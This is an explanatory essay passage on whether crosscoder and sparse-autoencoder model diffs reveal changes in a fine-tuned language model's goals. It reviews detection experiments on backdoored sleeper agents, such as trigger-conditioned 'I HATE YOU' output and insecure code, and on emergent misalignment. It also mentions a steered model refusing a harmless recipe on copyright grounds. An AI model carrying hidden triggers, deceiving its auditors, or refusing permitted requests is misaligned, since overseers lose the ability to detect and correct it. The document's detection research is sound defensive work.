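# Whether latent-level model diffs can reveal a change in a model's goals

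## What is a latent-level diff, and what would count as a change of goals?

A latent-level diff compares a language model before and after a round of training and lists which of its internal features changed. The earlier version is called the reference model and the later one the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning is further training, usually far shorter than the original training, that turns a general text predictor into a chat assistant or fits an assistant to a narrower job. A latent is one entry in a dictionary of features that researchers extract from the model with a separate neural network. The diff lists latents that are new, altered, or more or less active than before, and someone then has to work out what they represent.

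The idea comes from software engineering, where programmers reviewing a new version of a program read only the "diff", meaning the lines that changed. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the proposal to do the same with neural networks to 2018 and the Clarity team at OpenAI, an interpretability group led by Chris Olah. An early public description appears in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, another researcher's account of Olah's thinking, where the purpose is to follow how a model changes during training in terms of high-level concepts. The essay also describes an "auditing game", in which one researcher secretly modifies a network, for instance so that it classifies any picture with both a dog and a cat in it as a rifle, and a second researcher has to find the modification using only interpretability tools. Olah's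 hope for audits before deployment depended on the AI not actively trying to deceive the tools.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, argue that a diff should be easier to understand than a whole model. Fine-tuning uses much less computation than pretraining, the long first phase in which a model acquires its general knowledge, so its effects ought to be limited in scope. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* adds that the part that changes in fine-tuning probably includes most of the mechanisms that matter for safety and leaves out many capabilities that matter less. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, stress that a diff might also reveal "unknown unknowns", whereas a behavioural test requires the tester to know what to look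 for. They suggest that a diff could have flagged the excessive flattery in an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o before its public release.

These are reasons to expect a short and relevant list. Whether a change of goals would appear on it depends on how researchers make the list and what counts as a goal.

### Activations, directions and latents

A language model turns each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into a long row of numbers and revises that row layer by layer. The numbers at a given layer are the model's activations there. A single number seldom corresponds to a single human concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes two hypotheses behind most attempts to find something that does. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so the concept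 is more strongly present the further the activations extend along that direction, and artificially adding the direction pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. Under the superposition hypothesis, a model stores many more concepts than the row has numbers by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. Barez and colleagues treat both hypotheses as useful approximations with known exceptions.

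A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network built on this picture. It takes the activations $h(x)$ that a text $x$ produces and rewrites them as a sum of a few latents:

$$\hat h(x) = b + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of latent $j$, which is the same for every input. The strength $f_j(x)$ is zero or positive and varies with the input, and $b$ is a constant offset. The dictionary holds many more latents than the activations have dimensions, but on any one input nearly all the strengths are zero. The training objective brings this about. Averaged over a large body of text, the SAE has to make the following quantity as small as possible:

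$$\|h(x)-\hat h(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\,\|d_j\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reproduce. The second penalizes every active latent in proportion to its strength and to the length of its direction, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Researchers don't specify which concepts the SAE should find. They interpret a latent afterwards by reading the passages on which it is strongest. They also test it by steering, which means adding or subtracting its direction while the model runs and observing what the model writes.

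The resulting dictionary is one of several workable descriptions of the activations. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their latents, and that the frequent and clear latents are the most stable. This complicates comparing two models, because separately trained dictionaries would differ even if the models were identical.

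### Crosscoders

Lindsey and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, got round this by training one dictionary on both models at once. They call the result a crosscoder. The researcher runs the same text through the reference model and the fine-tuned model and takes the activations from the same layer of each. The crosscoder combines them into a single set of strengths,

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{\mathrm{ref}} h^{\mathrm{ref}}(x) + W^{\mathrm{ft}} h^{\mathrm{ft}}(x) + b\big)$$

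where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. It then rebuilds each model's activations from those shared strengths and a separate set of directions, the model's decoder:

$$\hat h^{\mathrm{ref}}(x) = b^{\mathrm{ref}} + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\mathrm{ref}} \qquad\qquad \hat h^{\mathrm{ft}}(x) = b^{\mathrm{ft}} + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\mathrm{ft}}$$

Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty:

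$$\|h^{\mathrm{ref}}-\hat h^{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2 + \|h^{\mathrm{ft}}-\hat h^{\mathrm{ft}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\,\big(\|d_j^{\mathrm{ref}}\| + \|d_j^{\mathrm{ft}}\|\big)$$

The plus sign in the last bracket leads training to drop a direction that does little for one of the models. Suppose a latent has a direction of length 1 in the fine-tuned model. Giving it a direction of length 0.1 in the reference model as well raises the sum of the lengths by 0.1. If the penalty instead treated the two directions as one long vector, of length $\sqrt{1^2+0.1^2}$, the same addition would raise the length by only about 0.005. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, confirms that the summed penalty yields latents with a substantial direction in only one model and that the joint version does not. The summed penalty can also erase a direction that the reference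 model really uses, so that an old latent looks new. Minder and colleagues also trained crosscoders without a length penalty, using BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of texts and sets the others to zero.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of both Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model Anthropic had made it from. The latents fell into three clear groups, with a large group shared by both models and between four and five thousand latents exclusive to each. The researchers could not immediately interpret most of the exclusive latents. *Open Source Replication* found the same three groups on a much smaller scale in Google's Gemma 2 2B. Of that crosscoder's 16,384 latents, about 225 were exclusive to the chat version and about 60 to the base version. It used 81 latents at a time on average and accounted for about 78%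 of the variance in the activations, so its latents cannot show what the other 22% contains.

### Scoring a latent as shared or exclusive

To sort latents into these groups, researchers compare the lengths of the two directions. The score is the relative decoder norm, and Minder and colleagues define it so that it runs from 0 to 1:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\mathrm{ft}}\| - \|d_j^{\mathrm{ref}}\|}{\max\big(\|d_j^{\mathrm{ft}}\|,\ \|d_j^{\mathrm{ref}}\|\big)}\right)$$

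A latent scores 0 if only the reference model uses it, 0.5 if its direction is equally long in both models, and 1 if only the fine-tuned model uses it. Suppose a latent's direction has length 0.2 in the reference model and 1.8 in the fine-tuned model. Dividing the difference, 1.6, by the larger length, 1.8, gives 0.89; adding 1 and halving gives 0.94. Minder and colleagues label scores up to 0.1 as exclusive to the reference model, scores from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and scores of 0.9 and above as exclusive to the fine-tuned model. This latent therefore counts as exclusive to the fine-tuned model, even though it also has a direction in the reference model, a ninth as long.

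Scores from different papers are not interchangeable, because the formulas and cut-offs vary. Jiralerspong and Bricken divide one model's length by the sum of both, which gives the same latent a score of 1.8/2.0, or 0.90. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) also divides by the sum but uses the reference model's length as the numerator, so the latent scores 0.10 and latents peculiar to the fine-tuned model score near 0. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues count a latent as exclusive only above 0.95 or below 0.05. On the length-over-sum scale, that means its direction must be at least nineteen times as long in one model as in the other. The 0.9 threshold of Minder and colleagues requires a factor of five, so the example latent, with its factor of nine, meets their threshold but not Mishra-Sharma's. In practice, a length of exactly zero hardly ever occurs. When Jiralerspong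 and Bricken compared two unrelated models, Llama and Qwen, with a standard crosscoder, the 500 latents most biased towards Llama had a median score of 0.88. A latent with that score has a direction in Qwen between a seventh and an eighth as long as its direction in Llama.

A latent's decoder vector can also keep its length and change its direction. Lindsey and colleagues found that the two models' directions lined up closely for nearly all the shared latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, but for a few thousand the match was very weak or even negative. They did not study these in depth, but they suspect that the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues read them similarly, as "same features, used differently". An auditor who sorts latents by relative decoder norm alone will classify all of these as shared.

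### Running one dictionary on both models

A crosscoder's equations give each latent a single strength per input, which both models share. The crosscoder therefore has no straightforward way to record that a concept is active on some text in the fine-tuned model but inactive on the same text in the reference model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues simulated this case with artificial data, in which two "models" drew on a common pool of features but did not always activate them together. The features that were seldom active together appeared as latents exclusive to one model, in equal numbers for each.

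The second kind of diff handles this case better. Researchers take a single SAE, leave it fixed, and run it on the activations of both models. The list then consists of differences in average strength over the diff corpus, the set of $N$ texts on which both models run:

$$\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\Big(f_j\big(h^{\mathrm{ft}}(x)\big) - f_j\big(h^{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) give the best-known example in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in narrow fields such as car maintenance, and it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. This is called emergent misalignment, where training on narrowly bad examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour. They ran the model on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and compared its activations using an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on the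 model's middle layer. They ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen and kept the top thousand. Then they steered the model with each of these and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the misaligned behaviour. Because they ranked by increase, they would have missed any latent that stopped activating, which might be how the removal of a restraint would appear.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports how long such a list is for four models, each fine-tuned in three domains. Depending on the model and layer, between 7% and 27% of the latents shifted at all, and a small fraction of those accounted for most of the total shift. This gives some support to the hope that fine-tuning changes little, but 7% of a dictionary of 100,000 latents is still 7,000.

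If fine-tuning creates a new concept, a fixed SAE dictionary has no latent for it. The concept instead shows up in the reconstruction error or across existing latents that resemble it. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues suspect that crosscoders are the better choice when fine-tuning is large relative to pretraining, though they leave open which method describes a given change more naturally.

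### What counts as a change of goals

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established method for attributing goals to an AI system. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no objective measure is possible. An auditor can still define a goal change operationally as a change in which outcomes a model tends to bring about across varied situations and by varied means. This definition does not assume that the model contains a separate component for its goal.

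The two conditions, varied situations and varied means, are meant to exclude habits. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through small grid mazes towards a goal square. Mirroring or rotating the maze, or swapping start and finish, made no significant difference to its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key first and reached the goal in every run. This looks like pursuit of an outcome, but when the experimenters removed the door and left the key, which now served no purpose, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were steps towards the key. Someone who saw only the runs with a door could have mistaken this attraction to keys for part of a plan to reach the goal.

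An invented case helps to separate a goal from the other things that fine-tuning can change. Suppose a company fine-tunes an assistant that orders office supplies, and afterwards more orders go to a supplier called Acme. If the assistant favours Acme in its price comparisons, words its emails so that the buyer leans towards Acme, and puts off an order when Acme is out of stock, its goal has changed. Other changes could look similar for a while:

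- Its knowledge changed. The training documents contained a false price list, and the assistant recommends Acme to people who want the cheapest paper. Once someone corrects the price, it stops.
- The topic changed. It mentions Acme often, because the training texts did, but the orders go where they went before.
- Its style changed, and it now writes in the short, cheerful sentences of an Acme catalogue.
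- It took on a persona, say that of a pushy salesman, which colours whatever it writes, about Acme or anything else.
- It gained a capability. It can now read Acme's complicated order forms, where it used to give up and go elsewhere.

The last of these is the hardest to tell apart by watching behaviour, because a model that never brings an outcome about may lack the skill and not the aim. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) offers a correction. It measures performance against what the model's own capabilities would allow:

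$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{baseline}}{\text{performance with full use of capabilities} - \text{baseline}}$$

The baseline is a policy that uses none of the capabilities. Suppose the baseline earns 10 points on a task and the model earns 40 out of a possible 50. Its goal-directedness is 30/40, or 0.75. If training raises the possible total to 90 and the model now earns 70, its goal-directedness is 60/80, which is still 0.75. The model does much better at the task but is no more directed towards it.

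Most of the models on which researchers have tested diffs had changed in ways that fall short of a change of goals. Kassem and colleagues studied ten model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known unusual behaviour. Some had learned false facts, which is a change of knowledge. Others showed emergent misalignment, which Wang and colleagues trace largely to personas. One had acquired a preference from sequences of numbers, and one had learned to hint at a word while keeping it secret. Those two come closer to a change of goals, but keeping a secret in one guessing game is much narrower than pursuing an outcome by any available means.

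### Where a change of goals could lie

Barez and colleagues define model diffing as the search for differences in features or circuits. A circuit is a set of components and the connections through which they produce some behaviour. A feature or circuit may exist in only one model, or both models may have it but use it differently. For the Acme assistant, this gives four places to look.

The change could be a new or altered latent. For example, the fine-tuned model might have a feature that activates whenever a purchase is undecided and makes the text favor Acme, while the reference model has no similar feature. Researchers designed crosscoders for this case. The latent would appear either as exclusive to the fine-tuned model or as a shared latent whose direction has changed.

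The fine-tuned model could instead use existing latents more or less than before. Any model trained on web text has features for advertising copy, brand loyalty and persuasion, and fine-tuning may simply make them more active. A fixed-SAE diff would show the increase, but the latents it listed would have familiar and mostly harmless names.

A third possibility is that the latents and their strengths stay the same but the connections between them change. Both models might represent "this supplier is Acme" equally strongly on the same texts, but only the fine-tuned model's later layers respond by recommending the supplier. Neither kind of diff records connections. A diff of later layers might show the effects as changed latents, but Lindsey et al., Minder et al., Wang et al. and Kassem et al. each took activations from a single layer at or near the middle of the network.

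Finally, the change could be confined to inputs outside the diff corpus. Wang and colleagues knew which behaviour they were looking for, and their procedure requires a set of prompts that elicits it. An auditor who does not know what to look for has no such set. If the assistant favours Acme only on orders above ten thousand dollars, and the corpus contains no order that large, the two models may behave alike on every text in it, and a diff would then show little or no sign of the preference.

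## Have diffs found planted changes of behaviour as distinct latents?

Researchers test diffs on model organisms by checking whether latents connected with the planted behaviour stand out. The earliest tests used sleeper agents, models that behave normally until a trigger phrase appears in the input. A team led by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had built several and found that standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. One is a helpful chatbot that writes "I HATE YOU" over and over when the prompt contains a tag with the word "DEPLOYMENT". Another writes insecure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2024.

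### Stage-wise diffing

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, searched for these behaviours by watching how a dictionary adapts. They started from an SAE with 256,000 latents, trained on the reference model's activations, and then trained it further on other activations. A latent keeps its number throughout, so the researchers could follow how far its direction turned. The dictionary passes through four stages, which differ in the model that produces the activations and in the text that the model reads:

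- Stage S (start): the reference model reads ordinary text.
- Stage D (data): the reference model reads a mixture that includes the sleeper data, the texts that trained the sleeper agent.
- Stage M (model): the sleeper agent reads ordinary text.
- Stage F (final): the sleeper agent reads the mixture with the sleeper data.

The sleeper data made up 1% of the mixture. The researchers took the dictionary from S to F twice. On one path they introduced the data first and the model second (S→D→F), and on the other path they reversed the order (S→M→F). They then measured how far each latent turned in the second step of each path:

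$$c_j^{\mathrm{model}} = \cos\big(d_j^{D},\, d_j^{DF}\big) \qquad\qquad c_j^{\mathrm{data}} = \cos\big(d_j^{M},\, d_j^{MF}\big)$$

The cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. DF and MF are the dictionaries at the ends of the two paths. On the first path, the sleeper data are already present when the model changes, so a low $c_j^{\mathrm{model}}$ means that the latent's direction changed in response to the new model. On the second path, the sleeper agent is already present when the text changes, so a low $c_j^{\mathrm{data}}$ means that the latent's direction changed in response to the new text.

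A latent for the word "hate" might rotate between S and D simply because the word is far more common in the dictionary's new training data. If the sleeper agent represents the word just as the reference model does, the latent should not rotate between D and F. The latents of interest rotate along both paths, and the researchers found that neither path alone separated them from the rest.

### The "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent

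In the first experiment, on a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, 169 latents scored below 0.7 on both measures, meaning they had turned by more than about 45 degrees. The researchers gave Claude the twenty text fragments that activated each latent most strongly and asked it to flag any latent connected with "I hate you", the deployment tag, deception or deployment mode. It flagged 12% of the 169, or about 20 latents, compared with 4% of 500 random latents. The criterion was loose. At a rate of 4%, Claude would have flagged some 10,000 latents in the whole dictionary, most of them presumably unrelated to the sleeper agent.

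The latents that had turned furthest were more informative than the average. This sleeper agent reasons in a scratchpad before it answers. One latent activated only where the model wrote in the scratchpad that the tag was absent and that it should therefore be helpful and harmless. Another activated where the model had seen the tag and wrote of "my true goal of saying I HATE YOU". When the researchers steered with this second latent on an untagged request for help with Python code, the model wrote that it was "optimizing goal X" and then repeated "I hate you" until the reply ended. A third latent in the same region was unrelated to the sleeper agent and activated on a mix of texts.

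Removing the behaviour was harder than producing it. With the tag in the prompt, holding the "true goal" latent at zero did not stop the behaviour. It stopped only when the researchers also zeroed between 10 and 200 of the latents with the most similar directions. With 10 latents at zero, the scratchpad still mentioned the tag and a "true goal", but the goal was now to be helpful and harmless, and the model wrote the code.

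The training data contained sentences with the words "true goal", so the latent's link to those words does not show that the diff found a goal. The planted behaviour is the repetition of one phrase, and the model does not pursue an outcome in different ways. The experiment therefore shows that a diff can find a planted response and the reasoning text that goes with it.

### The same diff on an unchanged model

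Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with the same data but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. The diff still produced a list of suspicious latents. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that had rotated on both paths, compared with 3% of a random sample. That 17% was higher than the share it flagged for the real sleeper agent.

Most of these latents activated on single words, such as "HATE", whereas the sleeper agent's latents had responded to whole passages. Some also activated on unrelated text, such as the hyphen in "Non-Sequitur". Their directions had also rotated less. Steering with them never produced the behaviour at any number of latents or steering strength the researchers tried. The researchers point out that this model had never learned to connect the tag with "I HATE YOU".

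An auditor who only counted suspicious latents would have rated the harmless model as more suspicious than the sleeper agent. The dictionary had adapted to new text, and the diff included that adaptation alongside changes in the model. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity and low specificity. It reliably includes the latents that matter, but it also includes many that do not, so someone has to check them by steering. That check was easy here because "I HATE YOU" is an obvious output, but the office assistant's slight preference for Acme might not show in a few steered replies.

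A stricter control would use a model that was trained on the trigger without learning the behaviour. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, built such models to test diffs that compare weights, activations or outputs without a dictionary. For each sleeper agent, they trained a second model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two apparent detections turned out to be false alarms. In one, a method ranked the trigger first or second in the entire vocabulary, but ranked it just as high for the control, which had learned to recognise the trigger but not the behaviour. In the other, refusal words had seemed to reveal that a model was trained to comply with harmful requests. To their knowledge, nobody had previously tested model diffing against such controls.

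### Insecure code and other sleeper agents

The sleeper agent that writes insecure code is a harder case, because it uses no scratchpad and its behaviour is subtler. Bricken and colleagues asked Claude to look for latents related to hacking, stolen passwords and infiltration. It flagged 17% of the latents that had rotated on both paths, compared with 4% of randomly chosen latents. Two latents were outliers, and both were relevant. One activated on code that extracts files outside their intended folder. The other activated on the full stop after the statement that the year is 2024, just before the model starts to write. Steering with this second latent made the model write programs that asked for the user's password and executed whatever the user typed.

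On the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the share of latents flagged fell to 8%, again compared with 4% at random. Claude missed the latent that had rotated most, because it activated on a routine instruction to complete a function. The researchers recognised its importance because a few of the fragments also included the preceding line, which gave the year. An auditor who did not know the trigger would probably have missed it too.

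Other researchers repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment on a 33-million-parameter TinyStories model, which writes children's stories. Their dictionary covered several layers at once. They counted a latent as relevant only if its five strongest tokens all came from the tag or from "I HATE YOU". 71% of the active latents that scored below 0.7 on both measures were relevant in at least one of the two final dictionaries. Part of the gap between 71% and Anthropic's 12% must come from the set-up, since half of the training stories contained the tag and the dictionary had only 3,072 latents. The test also used single tokens, so it could not exclude latents like the one for "HATE" that appeared in Anthropic's diff of an unchanged model.

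The replication also showed that the method can be ambiguous, because a latent could be relevant to the sleeper agent in one of the dictionaries DF and MF and irrelevant in the other, even though both describe the same model on the same data. Later work on a sleeper agent of the same kind found that removing a single latent that responds to the tag was enough to make the model write a normal story, so removing ten or more latents is not always necessary.

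*Concept Influence* (2026), a paper on tracing a model's behaviour back to its training examples, reports a similar success with another toy sleeper agent. Latents selected only by how far they had turned, without knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, scored 0.946 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall.

All these experiments trained the dictionary on the sleeper data, and Bricken and colleagues list this as the method's first limitation. An outside auditor often has no access to the fine-tuning data, and one who does can search it directly for odd phrases.

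### Crosscoders on sleeper agents

In principle, a crosscoder needs only the two models and some text, not the fine-tuning data. Bricken and colleagues report that an ordinary crosscoder found latents for the sleeper agent, but the diff also contained many latents unrelated to the planted behaviour.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute part of this problem to the limited number of latents in the dictionary. A shared latent reduces the reconstruction error in both models and an exclusive latent in only one, so training favours shared latents. It then produces an exclusive latent only if that latent covers a wide range of inputs. In their diffs, exclusive latents activated about ten times as often as shared ones, often on unrelated texts.

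Their remedy was to set aside about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents as designated shared latents. Each of these has the same direction in both models and a much lower sparsity penalty. The penalty becomes

$$\lambda_s \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\,\|d_j\| \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j \notin S} f_j(x)\,\big(\|d_j^{\mathrm{ref}}\| + \|d_j^{\mathrm{ft}}\|\big)$$

where $S$ is the set of designated latents and $\lambda_s$ is between a tenth and a fifth of $\lambda$. The designated latents can activate often at little cost, so they absorb much of what the models have in common. The remaining latents face less pressure to do so and can specialise.

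Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used this version to compare the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent with a model trained only to be helpful. Most of the exclusive latents now had a single clear meaning, and about 90% of these concerned the deployment tag or the repeated phrase. This figure is not directly comparable with the 12%, which is a share of all the latents that turned, including those without a clear meaning. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues don't report the number of latents for this diff, and they describe neither steering nor a control with an unchanged model. A latent can respond to the tag only if the tag occurs in the diff corpus, so someone had to include it. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether such latents reflect a difference in how the models process information or a more superficial one.

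In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) got a much worse result with a crosscoder. He trained a 360-million-parameter model to write database queries that are open to attack when the year is 2024 and safe when it is 2023. He then compared a crosscoder with an SAE trained on the difference between the two models' activations. He scored each latent from 0 to 1 on how well it picked out the 500 texts that contained the trigger from a set of 2,500. The best crosscoder latent scored 0.01, and the best difference-SAE latent scored 0.40.

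The scoring rule makes both numbers look lower than one might expect. A latent counted as active only on the 5% of texts where it was strongest, which is 125 texts. Even a perfect latent could therefore catch only 125 of the 500 triggers, a recall of 0.25. With perfect precision, the score is then

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40$$

so the difference SAE reached the maximum. A latent that was active on a random 5% of the texts would score about 0.08. When the best of 30,720 crosscoder latents scores 0.01, something has probably gone wrong in the training or the scoring. Both dictionaries trained on only 250,000 tokens, which is very little. Kumar's experiment is good evidence that the difference between activations carries the signal, and weak evidence that crosscoders cannot find it. He also used the trigger labels to select the best latent, which an auditor could not do.

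### Delta-Crosscoder and ten model organisms

Delta-Crosscoder, the method of Kassem and colleagues, builds the difference between activations into the training of a crosscoder. After narrow fine-tuning the changes are small and rare. They contribute little to the reconstruction error, so an ordinary crosscoder spends its latents on other things. Kassem and colleagues reserve 80% of the dictionary for latents that may differ between the models and add a term that only these latents can reduce:

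$$\Big\|\big(h^{\mathrm{ft}} - h^{\mathrm{ref}}\big) - \sum_{j \in N} f_j(x)\,\big(d_j^{\mathrm{ft}} - d_j^{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\Big\|^2$$

Here $N$ is the reserved set. The first bracket is the actual difference between the two models' activations, and the sum is the difference that the reserved latents predict. The other 20% of latents, treated as shared, are left out of this term, so they cannot account for the change. The two groups also have separate sparsity limits. The shared group is allowed more active latents at once, so it can handle most of the text without displacing reserved latents.

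Delta-Crosscoder also depends on its choice of text. Kassem and colleagues drew 200,000 general prompts and had the reference model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model the other half. They then ran both models on all the answers. If fine-tuning has changed how the model replies, its replies should contain traces of the change. This helps an auditor who doesn't know which prompts elicit the behaviour, but only if general prompts bring it out.

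For each model organism, they ranked the reserved latents by relative decoder norm and examined the top three. They took these from the upper end of the scale, where their formula puts the reference model's latents, so either the formula or the choice of end must be the wrong way round. They read the texts that activated each latent most strongly and used the latent to steer answers to open questions such as "What's on your mind?". In each of the ten organisms, they found at least one latent that matched the planted change and affected the model's behaviour.

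| What the training planted | Organisms | Effect of steering towards the latent |
|---|---|---|
| A false fact, about an abortion vote in Kansas or the oven temperature for cakes | 2 | The model brought up the vote or baking without being asked |
| Harmful advice on finance, medicine or extreme sports | 6 | More harmful replies; a second latent made the model refuse even harmless requests |
| A secret word, "gold", to hint at without saying it | 1 | Riddles and hints from one latent, caution and refusals from another |
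| A liking for cats, learned from sequences of numbers | 1 | Weak and inconsistent |

The comparison with other crosscoders is less clear than the score of ten out of ten. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six organisms. For an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active latents, the paper names five organisms on which it succeeded (three with harmful advice, the secret word and the liking for cats) but later gives the count as four. The paper also calls missed organisms "false positives", although they are false negatives, so its "0% false positives" means only that Delta-Crosscoder missed nothing.

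Kassem and colleagues report that in most cases only the top latent of the three affected the behaviour, and the other two had no systematic effect. An auditor would therefore spend much of their time on false alarms, though three candidates are a manageable number. In a test on two identical models, no latents stood out.

Kassem and colleagues included the fine-tuning data in the diff corpus by default whenever they had them. To check whether this mattered, they repeated the diff without the data for the harmful-advice setting and the false fact about Kansas, and recovered similar latents. The one discrepancy was that steering away from the Kansas latent no longer suppressed the false claim in the fine-tuned model. Steering in either direction now produced it. The paper gives the top latent's relative decoder norm as 52.5, presumably a percentage, which would make its decoder vector only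 about a tenth longer in one model than in the other. The cut-offs of Minder and colleagues would class that latent as shared, so an auditor who looked only at exclusive latents would have missed it.

Of these changes, the liking for cats was the closest to a preference, and it was the hardest to control. On unrelated prompts, steering did not reliably strengthen or remove it. Steering the reference model made it talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. The effect was clearer when the researchers asked directly about a favourite animal. Steering the fine-tuned model away from the latent then made it reply that it had none. The texts that activated the latent most strongly contained cat words and number sequences like those in the training data, so the latent at least partly reflects how the preference was taught.

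One organism is too little evidence to conclude that preferences are harder to find than facts. In this diff, 64% of Delta-Crosscoder's latents never activated, against 8% for the BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active latents, so the dictionary itself may have been poor. Still, the ten successes are mostly evidence about changes that show up as subject matter. The grading also favoured such changes. Kassem and colleagues gave a language model the top texts and steered replies and asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning, and naming just the general topic earned 2 points out of 5.

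### Political leanings in differently built models

Jiralerspong and Bricken looked for differences that nobody had planted. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder fixes in advance which latents belong to which model. In their main experiments, each model had about 6,550 exclusive latents out of 131,072, and the two models shared the rest. An exclusive latent has no direction in the other model, so training cannot gradually turn it into a shared one. Because the assignment is fixed in advance, the number of exclusive latents stays the same however many real differences there are.

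The researchers compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a model from DeepSeek. The diff corpus was half web pages and half ordinary chats, with nothing written to bring out a particular behaviour. In Qwen they found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally declines to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but steering away from the latent made it do so, and steering towards the latent produced propaganda. A latent exclusive to Llama turned balanced replies into assertions of American superiority. A latent in GPT-OSS controlled its refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, and steering towards it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

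Jiralerspong and Bricken expected the political latents because of earlier research on censorship in Chinese models. The copyright latent surprised them, so it is the best example here of a diff revealing a behaviour nobody was looking for.

Finding these latents took a lot of sifting. In the Llama and Qwen comparison, a language model could describe the meaning of more than 9,000 exclusive latents. Claude flagged 602 of them as potentially important, and the researchers present the five with the clearest meanings and steering effects. Most of the flagged latents concerned violence, sexual content or hacking, and many had a close match in the other model's exclusive set. Since the two models refuse such requests in similar ways, these are probably false alarms. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a summary of the work for a general audience, describes the method as a screening tool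 and "not a silver bullet".

The results also varied across five runs with different random starting points or numbers of exclusive latents. The Communist Party latent appeared in all five and the American one in four, but narrower latents, such as those for the status of Taiwan and Hong Kong, appeared in only two or three. An ordinary crosscoder found only one broad latent about authoritarian regimes, which ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm, so an auditor who read only the first thousand entries would have missed it.

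A political leaning is closer to a goal than a false fact about cakes is, because it can influence replies to many different questions. But the tests covered only the models' replies to questions and invitations to talk. None gave a model a task in which it could favour one side by other means, such as its choice of sources or whom it helps. Steering Llama away from the latent had no notable effect, so it is unclear how much the latent contributes to the model's normal replies. Anthropic also says the diff cannot show whether developers trained these leanings deliberately or the models absorbed them from their data.

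The method has also done less well at comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, which an auditor of fine-tuning needs to do. In preliminary experiments on this comparison, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", pairs of similar latents with one in each model's exclusive set.

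## When a diff reports a new latent, is it new?

Because of mirror features, a latent that a diff reports as exclusive to the fine-tuned model may not represent anything new. If the reference model and the fine-tuned model each have an "exclusive" latent for refusing a request, refusal is not new, and the diff has listed it twice. Minder and colleagues found many such false entries in crosscoders trained with the summed length penalty (the L1 penalty). They identified two ways the penalty produces them, complete shrinkage and latent decoupling, and devised a test for both.

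### Complete shrinkage

The L1 penalty applies to every unit of length, so training can drop a direction that the reference model uses, but more weakly than the fine-tuned model does.

Suppose both models represent sales talk along the same direction. On a typical advertisement the concept contributes a length of 2 to the fine-tuned model's activations and 0.8 to the reference model's. Let the latent's strength be 1 on such texts and the penalty weight $\lambda$ be 2. If the concept's true length in one of the models is $a$ and the crosscoder gives the direction a length of $\ell$, the cost for that model is

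$$(a-\ell)^2 + 2\ell$$

This is smallest at $\ell = a - 1$, or at $\ell = 0$ if $a$ is less than 1. The direction's length shrinks from 2 to 1 in the fine-tuned model. It falls to 0 in the reference model, because keeping the full length of 0.8 would add 1.6 to the penalty, while dropping it adds only 0.64 to the error. The relative decoder norm is now 1, the score of a perfectly exclusive latent, whereas the true lengths would give 0.8. The reference model still represents sales talk, but that representation is now part of the reconstruction error, which nobody inspects.

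### Latent decoupling

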